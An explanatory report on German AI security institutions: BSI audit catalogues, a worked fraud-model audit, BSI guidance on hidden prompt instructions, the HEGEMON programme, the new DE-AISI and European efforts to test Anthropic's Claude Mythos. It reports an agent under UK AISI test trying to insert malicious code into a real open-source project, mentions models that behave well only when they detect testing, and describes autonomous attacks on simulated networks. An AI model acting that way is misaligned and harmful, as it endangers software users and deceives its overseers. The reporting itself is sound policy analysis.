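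The two organisations also held yearly workshops with the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute on how to audit AI. The institute's *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022) called for audit methods that can give guarantees about an AI system's trustworthiness. Four years later, ANSSI's director still knew of no method that gives guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software.

The BSI's first catalogue, AIC4, covers cloud services that use machine learning, such as an image-recognition service that a company rents over the internet. It extends C5, the agency's general cloud security catalogue, and a customer usually needs an audit report on each. The BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* gives examples of how the two fit together. C5 already requires a provider to manage its risks systematically. Criterion SR-02 of AIC4 adds that the provider must account for AI-specific attacks,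 and DM-02 requires it to control access to training and input data. Under EX-01 and EX-02, the provider must analyse whether its service needs to be explainable and take suitable measures if so.

An auditor can check fairly easily whether a provider has carried out such an analysis, but it is much harder to check whether the resulting explanations are correct. The BSI acknowledges this and says it is an open question how far anyone can audit explainability or robustness at all.

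AIC4 is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. The BSI does not choose the auditors, take part in the audits or receive the reports, so it cannot readily know how many providers have been audited or how strict the auditors were. The BSI tells customers to study the reports themselves and to ask for new ones regularly, for example every year.

AIC4 is now mainly of historical interest. The BSI wrote it for methods that sort images or process text and speech, and has decided not to update it while international work on test criteria is moving so fast. But on its general page on AI, the BSI described the criteria as regularly revised.

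Two catalogues followed in 2025. One covers generative AI in the federal administration, so the ministry could use it for its chatbot. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), by the security consultancy usd, describes it as a non-binding guide that covers a system from development to decommissioning and includes guidelines for risk analysis, documentation and regular review.

The other is the BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025), published on 2 June. It is in English because the BSI wants banks and insurers throughout the EU to use it. The agency had invited bids to draw up the criteria and try them out in October 2023, in *Projekt 587 TP 1* (2023). Twenty months from tender to publication is reasonable for criteria that banks may use for years, but a test of a frontier model can't take that long to prepare.

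The finance catalogue is also broader than AIC4. For AIC4, the BSI explained that it had no mandate to judge ethical questions and considered bias only where it affected information security, but the finance catalogue has a section on fairness. The change is probably due to the AI Act, since the catalogue links each criterion to the relevant articles of the Act.

The latest step is A5, short for AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture. The BSI published a draft in German in the summer of 2026 and accepted comments until 31 August. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the first criteria form a baseline module for any AI system, whatever its technology or use. The audit method follows C5 and ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors. usd presents A5 as the BSI's first criteria and audit method for trustworthy AI, although the earlier AIC4 partly fits that description. A5 is new in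 that it does not depend on a particular industry or kind of service.

A5 fits a plan that the BSI proposed to parliament while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The agency wanted general security standards for all AI applications, combined with specific ones for particular industries and uses. A5's baseline module could provide the general standards, and catalogues like the one for finance could provide the specific ones. As of early December 2026, the BSI does not appear to have published a final version of A5 or a response to the comments. Until the final version is published, companies can practise with the draft but may have to repeat some of the work.

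### Auditing a fraud-detection model

For example, a bank that uses an AI model to flag suspicious card payments for staff to review could assess itself against the finance catalogue or hire an outside auditor. It would probably be using the catalogue by choice, because the AI Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring.

The audit starts with a description of the system. The bank has to say whether the audit covers only the model, or also the payment data it receives and the screen on which staff see its warnings. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a research paper independent of the BSI, recommends that the scope also set out the exact claim being tested, the disturbances and failures to consider, and the reasons for leaving anything out. Otherwise, a bank could truthfully report that its model is robust against typing errors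 without saying whether it is also robust against manipulation by criminals.

The bank then answers a questionnaire about the system and its risks, and the answers determine which criteria apply. A fraud model that never writes to customers, for example, would presumably not have to meet the criteria on labelling AI-generated content. *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, by the consultancy d-fine, counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas. iason's 2025 paper of the same title lists the areas as AI security and robustness, IT security, monitoring, performance, governance, human oversight, fairness, transparency, data quality and management, and development.

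For each criterion, the catalogue lists requirements, suitable test methods, possible tools and references to the relevant rules. Some tests involve reading documents, and others involve trying out the system. The criterion numbers and subjects in this table come from Advisori's *Strategic AI governance in the financial sector* (2025), and the last column gives examples of what an auditor could do.

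| Criteria | Subject | What a tester could examine |
|---|---|---|
| AISR-17, AISR-18 | Protection against model theft and manipulated output | How many trial payments a criminal needs to learn what the model lets through; how many known frauds pass after small changes |
| HO-01 to HO-04 | Monitoring by humans | How often staff correct the model when it is wrong, and how long they have for each warning |
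| TR-01 | Explainability of models that matter for decisions | Whether the reason given for a warning really affects the model's score |
| AISR-19 | Management of the remaining risk | Whether the bank has recorded the weaknesses it accepts, and who accepted them |

To measure performance, the auditor could run the model on a month of past payments, say one million, of which 1,000 were fraudulent. If the model flags 5,000 payments and 800 of them are fraudulent, it catches 80% of the frauds, but 84% of the payments it flags are legitimate. Overall accuracy would be a useless measure here, because a model that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

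The auditor could then alter the 800 detected frauds, changing only what a criminal controls, such as the amount, the time or the choice of shop. If 320 of them now pass as legitimate, the model catches 48% of the fraud instead of 80%. The lower figure is a much better guide to how the bank will fare against criminals who adapt.

Assessing human oversight requires a similar calculation. At ten minutes per warning, reviewing 5,000 warnings a month takes more than 800 hours, enough work for five or six people. If the bank has assigned only two, most of the reviews are probably a formality, even if the written procedure looks good.

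Explanations are less reliable evidence. The BSI's 2025 white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* warned about methods that calculate an explanation after a model has produced its result, and described their limits for assessing AI products. A company under audit has an interest in choosing the method that makes its model look most sensible. The auditor would do better to change the part of the input that supposedly triggered a warning and check whether the model's score changes.

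The catalogue gives the auditor less help with the final step, reaching a verdict. usd points out that it sets no specific methods, thresholds or testing processes, so it doesn't determine whether 48% is good enough. The auditor can compare the figure with the bank's own target, but a bank that sets a low target will pass more easily. The ISAE 3000 standard used for A5 regulates how an auditor gathers evidence and words an opinion, which should make reports easier to compare, but it has no pass mark for fraud models either.

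The BSI has some reason to avoid fixed thresholds. Missing a €20 fraud and wrongly blocking a salary payment do very different amounts of harm, and the right balance between the two errors varies between banks. A threshold that suited all of them would probably be too low to be useful. But the BSI could require every bank to publish or at least record its thresholds before the tests begin, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

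According to usd, the BSI describes meeting the criteria only as a "possible contribution" to compliance with the AI Act, so a good result does not prove that a system complies. usd, which sells audits of this type, also reported in August 2025 that some were already under way in the financial sector, but it did not name any bank.

Despite these weaknesses, this kind of audit suits AI better than a certificate for one fixed version. An auditor can return every year and check how the bank tests new versions between visits, which matters for a model that the bank retrains whenever criminals change their methods.

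### Attacks on language models

The BSI first published its overview of generative AI in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, and has since extended it to cover images and video as well as text. The overview is for companies and authorities that want to use generative models. The agency's Saarbrücken unit has stressed that the filters in language models usually give only partial protection against misuse and attacks.

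A later guide covers instructions hidden in websites, emails or code files, which the BSI counts as evasion attacks. The guide recommends technical filters, carefully designed prompts and organisational measures. But the BSI warns that there is "no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* adds that the measures force attackers to use more resources and can limit the damage.

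If no filter can stop every attack, developers have to limit what a successful attacker can do. The BSI and ANSSI developed this idea together in 2025. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises their recommendations as restricting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and having humans supervise critical ones. "Zero trust" means no part of a system trusts another just because they share a network.

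For the ministry's chatbot, this would mean checking each clerk's access rights and having a human approve any message that leaves the ministry. An auditor could test both limits without knowing how the model works. The protection would be weaker when the user is the head of personnel, who has access to all the files, or when the person approving messages doesn't read them.

These publications give auditors a good list of attacks to try but, like ANSSI's risk analysis, do not compare particular models.

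### HEGEMON: comparing models for the security authorities

The German research programme HEGEMON is meant to make such comparisons possible for a few tasks. It belongs to the Cyberagentur, an agency for high-risk cybersecurity research that the federal government founded in 2020 under the joint leadership of the defence and interior ministries. Cyberagentur's *Making ChatGPT & Co usable for security domain applications* (2025) gives the example of a soldier who uses AI to summarise a long order, where an error could be dangerous. At the time, there were no comprehensive tests of AI models for German security work.

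The Cyberagentur opened the call for bids in June 2025 and later selected four teams. Its *Europe's path to a more transparent application of foundation models* names them as the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence with the company GAF, the company dida Datenschmiede, the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, and the Institute for Applied Computer Science in Leipzig. Experts from the BSI, the armed forces and ZITiS, which develops technology for the security authorities, helped assess the bids. Daniel Gille, the Cyberagentur's director of AI, called their assessments very well founded and close to practice. The BSI's known part in HEGEMON is therefore to advise on whom to fund, and it does not run the tests.

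All four teams adapt existing models to summarise facts about a country, turn satellite and aerial images into map data, and answer questions about a map. If a map shows 20 clinics and the chatbot lists 18 of them plus three that do not exist, it has found 90% of the clinics, but one in seven of its answers is wrong. A useful benchmark has to report both kinds of error, because a rescue team might mind the invented clinics more than the missing ones.

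Each team also builds its own benchmark, with tasks, measures and test data, and every model has to take the other teams' tests. Teams have a reason to write tests that suit their own models, but their rivals can gain by showing that those tests are too easy. The teams also attack one another's solutions to test their robustness. A separate platform, operated with the company GISA, runs all the models under identical conditions and publishes a ranking.

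The teams have to submit their models to this platform, and this requirement probably favours models with public weights. HEGEMON may therefore help the security authorities choose a model they can run themselves, but provide little information about the strongest models on the market.

The programme lasts three years, with tests after nine, 20 and 36 months. Bidders had until 31 July 2025 to submit their first proposals, so the first test was due no earlier than May 2026 and the last is due no earlier than August 2028. No test results appear to be public. The Cyberagentur pays the full cost of the research and lets the teams keep the rights to their work, but it states no budget in its two announcements.

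### A secure chatbot with a dangerous model

The ministry's chatbot could pass every test in the catalogue for the federal administration even if the model behind it could break into a hospital's network for someone who rents the model through another account. An auditor would have no reason to look for this, because the catalogues concern the risks that a system creates for its operator and the people it affects.

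The auditor would also lack the means, because a bank or ministry can give the auditor access to its own application, records and staff, but usually not to a version of the developer's model without safeguards.

The BSI has also examined the wider danger in a report on how AI changes the cyber threat landscape. It found that language models make it easier for inexperienced people to carry out attacks, for example by helping them write malicious software or deceive their victims. The report helps organisations prepare, but it describes a general trend. To find out whether a new model adds to the danger, the BSI would need to let it attack a simulated network, as UK AISI does.

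The BSI is better placed to do this than its catalogues suggest. Its staff have attacked cryptographic hardware and studied attacks on language models, and it could build or borrow the simulated networks. Nothing in its published AI work suggests that it also has specialists in biological weapons or loss of control.

Some of the likely auditors also want Germany to go further. In *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, TÜV-Verband and its partner, the TÜV AI.Lab, call for independent tests of frontier AI and for building the expertise to carry them out. The inspection companies would gain business from such tests, but they also know from their audits how little examining a finished product can reveal about what else its model can do.

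## Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute and the dispute over its host

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to create a national institute to study the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. The AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) opened in Berlin on 31 August. For now it relies on two existing authorities, the BSI and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. Industry associations, researchers and lawyers disagree about whether such authorities are suitable hosts, and the government has not said where the institute will be housed permanently.

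### From the decision to the start

Germany promised to support institutes of this kind in May 2024, around the time of an AI summit in Seoul, so the decision took more than two years. Anthropic's hacking model, Claude Mythos, seems to have sped it up. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the subject gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use the model against the German financial system.

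Accounts of the institute's task differ. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* says the goal is to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. Pralle and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), also think the council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* describes a broader task, covering both security, meaning protection against cyberattacks, and safety, meaning that models do not become dangerous for humanity. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) adds that the institute is to review laws for emergencies.

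The government describes the first phase as a "virtual" institute with a nucleus in the BSI, which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which covers safety. The digital ministry and the interior ministry, to which the BSI belongs, set up the institute jointly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). A spokesperson for the digital ministry said in early August that the nucleus was already working and in contact with the AI Office and with counterparts in France and Britain. The institute officially started a few weeks later without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

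In the second phase, the institute is supposed to gain capacity and cover more subjects. It would also assess the opportunities of AI, help make Germany more resilient, and share security findings with companies and civil society. The government has given no date for this phase.

The public competition was mostly over which city would host the institute. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of parliament proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. The Saarland offered financial help, possibly including the institute's rent for a time. It had a good case because Saarbrücken has the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the cybersecurity centre CISPA, and branch offices of both the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to the ministries, and has not settled the location for the second. Pralle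 and colleagues favour keeping the institute in Berlin because it will often have to advise the government at short notice and sometimes discuss classified material. This seems right, although the testing itself could be done just as well in Saarbrücken.

The BSI has said that DE-AISI's design excludes regulatory work and market surveillance, the checking of products under the AI Act. But both authorities behind the institute have enforcement powers, the BSI in information security and the Federal Network Agency over AI systems. The agency announced on 29 July that a new German law had made it the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact and the complaints office for the AI Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It took on these duties and its role in the institute within about five weeks of each other.

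### Staff, money and work up to December

In July, the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure. The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a notice of 27 October about another government answer to parliament, reports that there were still no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, and that the institute would grow step by step.

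No headcount or budget for the institute's first phase appears to be public, nor does any model evaluation, agreement with a developer or director's name. The German speakers at a conference panel about the institute on 23 September came from its parent authorities. AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026) lists the vice-president of the Federal Network Agency and a head of department at the BSI, alongside a deputy director from UK AISI.

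For now, DE-AISI resembles INESIA in that both governments initially drew on experts they already employed instead of founding a new organisation. The German arrangement is simpler, with two parent authorities instead of four, and the government intends to expand it. Until then, the institute can do work that requires only a competent team and computers, such as testing models whose weights are public. This would be useful practice and would give ministries and developers a first result by which to judge the institute.

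### The British model

Nearly everyone in the German debate refers to UK AISI. In its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, the digital industry association Bitkom recommends following the British institute as closely as possible. The table compares the two institutes with Bitkom's recommendations.

| | UK AISI | DE-AISI, early December 2026 | Bitkom's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
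| Place in the state | Part of the science ministry | Virtual core in two authorities, under two ministries | Federally owned company attached to the digital ministry |
| Staff | More than 250 | Not public | No number; a technical head of international standing comes first |
| Money | £66 million a year (about €76 million) | Not public | At least €100 million for the first two years, then at least €75 million a year |
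| Pay | More competitive than the rest of the civil service | Presumably ordinary federal scales | Outside the federal scales |
| Power to compel developers | None | None of its own, though both parent authorities enforce other rules | None |

The British figures come to about €300,000 per employee, which covers much more than salaries. At that rate, Bitkom's €50 million a year for the first two years would support roughly 165 people. That is about four times the size of the AI Office's safety unit, and probably more people than a new institute could recruit in two years if it hired only the best candidates.

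Money only partly explains the British institute's success. Founded in 2023, the institute recruited leading researchers and experts from AI companies within its first eleven weeks, and the then prime minister personally helped recruit the first of them. Bitkom describes it as a kind of technology start-up inside a ministry, with little bureaucracy and preferential access to the state's computers. Other parts of the British government now regularly ask it for advice. The German institute has been open for more than eleven weeks and has not announced any prominent appointments.

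Britain has no legal right of access to the models UK AISI tests before release. Developers give access voluntarily, and Bitkom thinks they do so because the institute's work is good enough to help them. Wählisch points out that the institute therefore can't make a company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release, and that it may lose access to the next model if it criticises the company too sharply. The company can mention in its own report that the government tested the model but leave out what the government found. Good access isn't permanent either. Pralle and colleagues cite recent reporting on UK AISI as a sign that access before release may be hard to obtain under any arrangement.

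Germans who want to copy the institute should also study its mistakes. Wählisch recounts that in July 2026 an agent the institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent had internet access, and nobody was actively watching it. The institute itself disclosed the incident.

Germany is also late, as Bitkom lists nine countries that already have such an institute. Every additional government tester takes up a developer's staff time and creates another place from which secrets could leak, so a tenth institute has to offer something the others don't. DE-AISI could specialise in attacks on the control systems that German factories and power companies use. If it only repeated the British tests, a developer could reasonably suggest that Germany ask the UK for the results.

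### What the parties want

Bitkom wants a research institute with a narrow mandate. It would test frontier models, study ways to make them safer, and write regular assessments of frontier AI for all ministries. It would cover hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. The government has given responsibility for the institute to two ministries, but Bitkom wants one clearly in charge so that the institute can decide quickly.

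Bitkom has an interest in this design because a well-funded institute that can neither regulate nor ask about workers' rights would suit its members. It says it has 2,300 of them, including almost all the global players of the digital industry. Other supporters of a narrow mandate have different interests. Kira, a small non-profit centre for AI risks, has called for an independent scientific institute since March 2025, more than a year before the decision. Its *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in parliament's lobby register, says the institute should deal with AI-enabled threats to national security and should not be a regulator. *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), by KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, argues that an institute is needed to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. The association also wants Germany and Europe to build their own AI tools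 for detecting and repelling these attacks.

Researchers from DFKI, CISPA, Oxford and Freiburg have proposed something closer to a national hub. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* quotes a member of the group, Kevin Baum, who warns that building "another centre" would add to fragmentation. He wants "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, developers, German industry, science, politics and authorities such as the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. The group's guiding principle is to enable AI rather than slow it down. According to Wählisch, DFKI researchers also want the institute to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement.

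Like Bitkom, the researchers have something to gain, because their own centres would be part of the umbrella organisation. They are right that Germany has a lot of scattered expertise, and ignoring DFKI and CISPA would be foolish. But an umbrella organisation would not by itself provide a team to test models, as INESIA already shows. Its four members have the knowledge but no permanent team. The wider remit would also duplicate existing work. The BSI has catalogues for auditing AI systems, and the Federal Network Agency can now investigate software that ranks job applicants. A young institute that tried to cover hospitals, police forces and personnel departments as well as frontier models would probably do all of it superficially.

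PulseAugur's *Germany establishes independent AI Security Institute*, an aggregator's summary of an online post, reports the objection that the BSI already handles many of the new institute's responsibilities. No major organisation appears to have argued this at length in public. In its favour, the BSI led the government's work on AI security until the decision, has staff who know how to attack secure systems, and could have started with a larger budget and a clear mandate. The government partly accepted this reasoning when it built the first phase on the BSI. The arguments against leaving all the work there concern developers' trust, pay, and dangers other than hacking.

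In LawAI's contribution, Pralle and colleagues regard a limited liability company (GmbH) owned by the federal government as a promising legal form for the institute, and Bitkom wants the same. The state would remain responsible for the task, but the organisation could hire and spend more freely than a public authority. Pralle and colleagues add that the institute shouldn't be limited to models that the AI Act classes as posing a systemic risk, because a specialised model could be just as dangerous.

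### Would developers share secrets with an enforcer?

The worry is that cooperating with DE-AISI could leave a developer worse off than refusing. Suppose a developer lends DE-AISI an unreleased model without its safeguards, and an official of the Federal Network Agency working in the nucleus notices that the model is much better at attacking power grids than the developer's documents suggest. The agency asks the Commission to use its powers over models. The Commission then demands documents, finds a breach and fines the developer.

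Pralle and colleagues consider this risk serious enough to justify keeping the institute at a distance from both authorities. They argue that developers also need to know whether a scientific partner could later acquire regulatory tasks. Bitkom wants the institute's mandate to explicitly exclude such tasks.

The risk is smaller than it sounds, because the Federal Network Agency cannot itself punish a developer for breaking the Act's rules on models. Since this summer's amendment, it is also no longer responsible for most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, so it would seldom investigate a chatbot from OpenAI or Anthropic. Usually it could at most send a tip to the AI Office, which would have to collect its own evidence. The BSI's powers mostly concern operators of essential services and the security of IT products, and a developer might well worry more about the intelligence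 service under the same ministry.

Developers' conduct so far doesn't suggest that enforcement powers determine whether they share their models. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission a new model while Anthropic had not given it Mythos, although both companies faced the same future regulator, with much stronger powers than any German authority. OpenAI also supports a German institute, and its *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), a lobby-register entry of 5 August, says that the company is contributing its experience from abroad. The entry is encouraging but does not commit OpenAI to lending Germany anything.

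Still, even a small risk can matter if the developer gains nothing by taking it, and the BSI's statements give developers some cause for doubt. In March, before the decision on the institute, the BSI (2026) told parliament that it supported closely linking the Federal Network Agency's market surveillance with the BSI's technical expertise. It has since said that DE-AISI will carry out no market surveillance. These statements are compatible, because one agency can do both jobs, but the developer has to trust that the staff who do them will not talk to each other.

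Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could share only general findings about frontier AI with the two authorities, and nothing about a particular developer that a regulator could use. A separate company could do this easily. In the first phase, however, the people testing the models work for those authorities, so they would have to withhold what they learn about a developer from their own employers.

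The government could reduce the problem without waiting for the second phase. It could name the people who work for the institute, release them from all enforcement cases, keep their files on separate systems, and publish these rules for developers. Companies with lawyers on both sides of a deal use similar barriers. These barriers aren't perfect, but they would be better than a general assurance, and the government could set them up in weeks without a new law.

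The present hosts are also better equipped to handle secrets. BSI staff who work on classified systems already have security clearances, and the agency has premises for classified work. A new company would start without either. Bitkom acknowledges that its proposed company would need a legal basis for access to classified material, and expects this only in the medium term. Until then, the company's testers could measure how well a model hacks but could not compare the result with what German intelligence knows about real attackers. A developer worried about theft should also prefer an agency that has protected state secrets for decades to a new company.

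The BSI therefore seems a reasonable place for hacking tests for the first year or two, if the barriers exist. The Federal Network Agency has no obvious advantage in testing unreleased models that would make up for the suspicion its new role creates.

### Pay

Germany's digital minister has said that the institute should have "top expertise from world-class experts". Such experts are expensive. Pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen by 45% since 2023, according to a report by the payroll company Rise that Pralle and colleagues cite.

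An ordinary authority can't offer higher pay because public-sector pay agreements bind it. Turning the institute into a company would not be enough either, because organisations that depend on federal funding are normally subject to the Besserstellungsverbot, which forbids them to pay staff better than comparable federal employees. The institute would still need an exemption from parliament.

SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, is a precedent. It is also a company wholly owned by the state, and a 2023 law lets it decide for itself to pay above the federal level where there are compelling reasons. The reasoning was that a public body competing for rare specialists has to be able to negotiate quickly and make a binding offer, because it could lose candidates while waiting for a ministry's permission.

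Paying 40 specialists €100,000 a year more each than the federal scales allow would cost the institute €4 million, or about 5% of the €75 million that Bitkom proposes. The main obstacle is therefore getting the government to grant the exemption, and even doubling the budget would not remove it.

SPRIND's law also lets it manage 30% of its yearly federal allocation more freely and carry that share over into later years. For an institute with €75 million, this would be €22.5 million. If a developer postponed a release from November to February, an institute under ordinary budget rules might have to spend its computing money by the end of the year or lose it, and then have too little when the model arrives. Under SPRIND's rule, it could carry the money over until the release.

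None of this strictly requires a company. UK AISI pays competitive salaries although it is part of a ministry, and Pralle and colleagues leave open whether German public law could allow something similar. A special pay rule for a few dozen posts at the BSI might be quicker to pass than a law founding a company, though it would probably annoy the BSI's other experts, who would be doing comparable work for less pay.

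Setting the institute up as a company would not make it independent either. As the sole owner, the government could appoint the director and give instructions. LawAI's lawyers see this as an advantage because it preserves democratic control. Wählisch is more concerned about political influence and cites the American institute, which the Trump administration renamed in 2025 and directed more towards innovation and competitiveness. He recommends stable funding, public research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results. The government could grant or deny these whether the institute is an authority or a company.

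High pay may not be the main attraction. Bitkom expects the best people to come for the mission, the speed and the quality of their colleagues, so it wants to hire the technical head first. This is plausible, but Bitkom also proposes releasing the institute's money in stages, only as it succeeds in hiring top people, which could make recruitment harder. A researcher with a secure job in London may want the funding to be in place before joining. It would make more sense to guarantee funding for the founding team's salaries and computers for several years, and to attach conditions only to later growth.

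### Dangers other than hacking

A cybersecurity agency will naturally notice hacking before other AI risks. The BSI's published work on AI, from its criteria for cloud services to its advice on hidden instructions, is almost entirely about attackers, data and reliable systems. The National Security Council's decision seems to have the same focus. There is a real danger that DE-AISI will run good hacking tests and do little else.

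The government's division of labour is supposed to prevent this by giving safety to the Federal Network Agency. But that agency's experience is with power lines, mobile networks and parcel prices, and lately with the AI Act. This work doesn't prepare its staff to judge whether a model's answer would help make a pathogen more infectious, or whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Unless the agency has hired people who can judge these things without announcing it, neither half of the institute has the specialists that AI safety requires.

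Pralle and colleagues give genome language models as an example of what a cybersecurity host could easily miss. These models learn from DNA sequences roughly as chatbots learn from text, and some could help to design dangerous pathogens. Such a model may be unable to hold a conversation or write code. It might not count as a general-purpose model under the AI Act, and an agency focused on hacking would have no reason to examine it. But under a broad definition, an institute would have to monitor every specialised model in biology and chemistry, and could neglect frontier models as a result.

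The best defence of the present arrangement is that hacking is the most urgent danger and the one Germany can test soonest. Models that find and exploit software flaws already exist, the BSI has people who understand the results, and a hacking test produces a number that others can check. A small team can reasonably start there. The name "security institute" doesn't rule out work on other risks, since UK AISI is also called a security institute and studies biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and loss of control as well.

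However, reasonable first steps tend to become permanent. If the first twenty people are all security testers, they will build hacking ranges, hire more security testers and ask for more ranges in the next budget. The government could avoid this by reserving some of the earliest posts for specialists in other subjects. Two or three biologists with security clearance would be enough to start working with the Robert Koch Institute (the federal public health institute) and foreign partners. Expertise on loss of control is harder to borrow from another authority, because no traditional branch of government deals with it. This is the strongest argument for the researchers' roof, as university groups could supply people and methods that neither the BSI nor the Federal Network Agency has.

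### Who has to act on a finding

Wählisch considers this more important than the institute's size or location, and asks which authority could demand corrective action, when the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office would have to be involved, and when the public should hear about it. The government does not appear to have answered these questions.

Suppose that, three weeks before a model's release, DE-AISI discovers that the model can take over a hospital's ventilation and door controls by using an unknown flaw in software installed in hundreds of hospitals. DE-AISI also finds that an ordinary user can get round the model's safeguards in an afternoon.

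The software's manufacturer has to repair the flaw, and the BSI can warn the hospitals. Neither needs to know which model found it. The government does need to know that a model with this ability will soon be on the market, so it can prepare for more attacks of the same kind. The developer is responsible for the weak safeguards. If it does nothing, only the AI Office has powers over the model, and it may not have the right to act before release.

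With the BSI as host, the warning to hospitals could go out the same day, because the testers and the people who warn hospitals have the same employer. A separate company would first need a legal basis for passing on the information and someone at the BSI authorised to receive it. The BSI's speed is a considerable advantage, since hours can matter once an attacker has the same model. A separate company could preserve this advantage if its agreements with developers stated from the outset that it always reports flaws in other companies' products to the BSI. Developers would have little reason to object, because these reports reveal almost nothing about their models.

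The safeguards are more difficult. If DE-AISI shares only general findings, as Pralle and colleagues suggest, it could tell the AI Office that some models have weak safeguards, but the Office could not act on that. If DE-AISI names the model, the Office can act, but the next developer may refuse to cooperate. Any host would face this conflict, whether it is the BSI or a company owned by the digital ministry.

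A fixed procedure could make the problem less severe. The institute would first tell the developer, allow an agreed time for repairs, perhaps two weeks for a serious weakness, and then repeat the test. It would inform the AI Office only if the danger remained, and the developer would have accepted this rule before handing over the model. Careful developers would rarely be affected and might value a second opinion before release. Some developers would refuse to sign. DE-AISI could still test their models after release, when anyone can buy access, but it would then have the public version with its filters, and the hospitals would have lost three weeks.

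The institute will also need a way to show that its work has an effect. Wählisch proposes counting how often a company changed its model because of the institute's tests, an authority used the tests to avert an incident, or critical infrastructure became better protected. Where the details are secret, the institute could publish totals or anonymised examples. In the hospital case, for instance, it could later report how many operators had installed the repair and how long they took, without naming the developer.

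## How ANSSI, the BSI and ENISA sought access to Claude Mythos in 2026

European agencies had to deal with a powerful hacking model before DE-AISI existed. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious weaknesses in software, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software. According to heise's *Anthropic*, the first members were twelve American technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name.

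A cybersecurity agency could want such a model to evaluate its hacking ability. It could also want to do what Glasswing's members do, and search the software of ministries and hospitals for flaws before criminals find them. In 2026 officials and journalists used "access" to mean either of these, and sometimes just a promise of one.

### April: talks for the BSI, nothing for ANSSI

The BSI came closest to getting access at first. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said the agency was in contact with Anthropic and had learned something about how Mythos works from personal discussions with the developers, but had not been able to test it. The German news agency dpa reported the statement on 11 April in *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). Plattner expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with software vulnerabilities.

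Politico then asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about their contacts with Anthropic. Only the BSI confirmed that it was in talks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. ENISA declined to comment. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the code of practice, but the Commission did not answer when asked whether those talks covered Mythos. Heise mentions that some European authorities had received partial information, and these may have included other agencies that Politico asked.

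The Dutch cybersecurity agency told Politico that the impact of the vulnerabilities was "difficult to verify without technical details", according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*. An agency that hears of thousands of weaknesses, but not which programs contain them, can't tell a hospital which software to fix first.

ANSSI's position became public on 30 April, when its director, Vincent Strubel, told the parliamentary inquiry that the agency had no access to Mythos and was relying on indirect accounts. From these he concluded that the model was a notable step on a predictable path, that other developers were already reaching comparable levels, and that the next generation would go further. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he thought the model could help a human attacker find and exploit flaws, but that understanding the victim's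 network and carrying out the whole attack still required a human.

By then Britain had published evidence that pointed the other way.

### What the British tests measured

UK AISI published its results on 13 April, six days after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network with no human carrying out the steps. The institute concluded that the model could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended systems once an attacker had access to the network.

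Strubel's statement may still have been right for well-defended networks, on which UK AISI took no position. But he told the same inquiry that basic vulnerabilities are everywhere, so many French organisations probably resemble the British test network more than a well-defended one. ANSSI could read the published British results without Anthropic's permission, but it couldn't check them or repeat the attack on a network built like a French hospital's.

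The institute used two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates the company network, and "Cooling Tower" focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not completed; 16 steps on average | Not completed |
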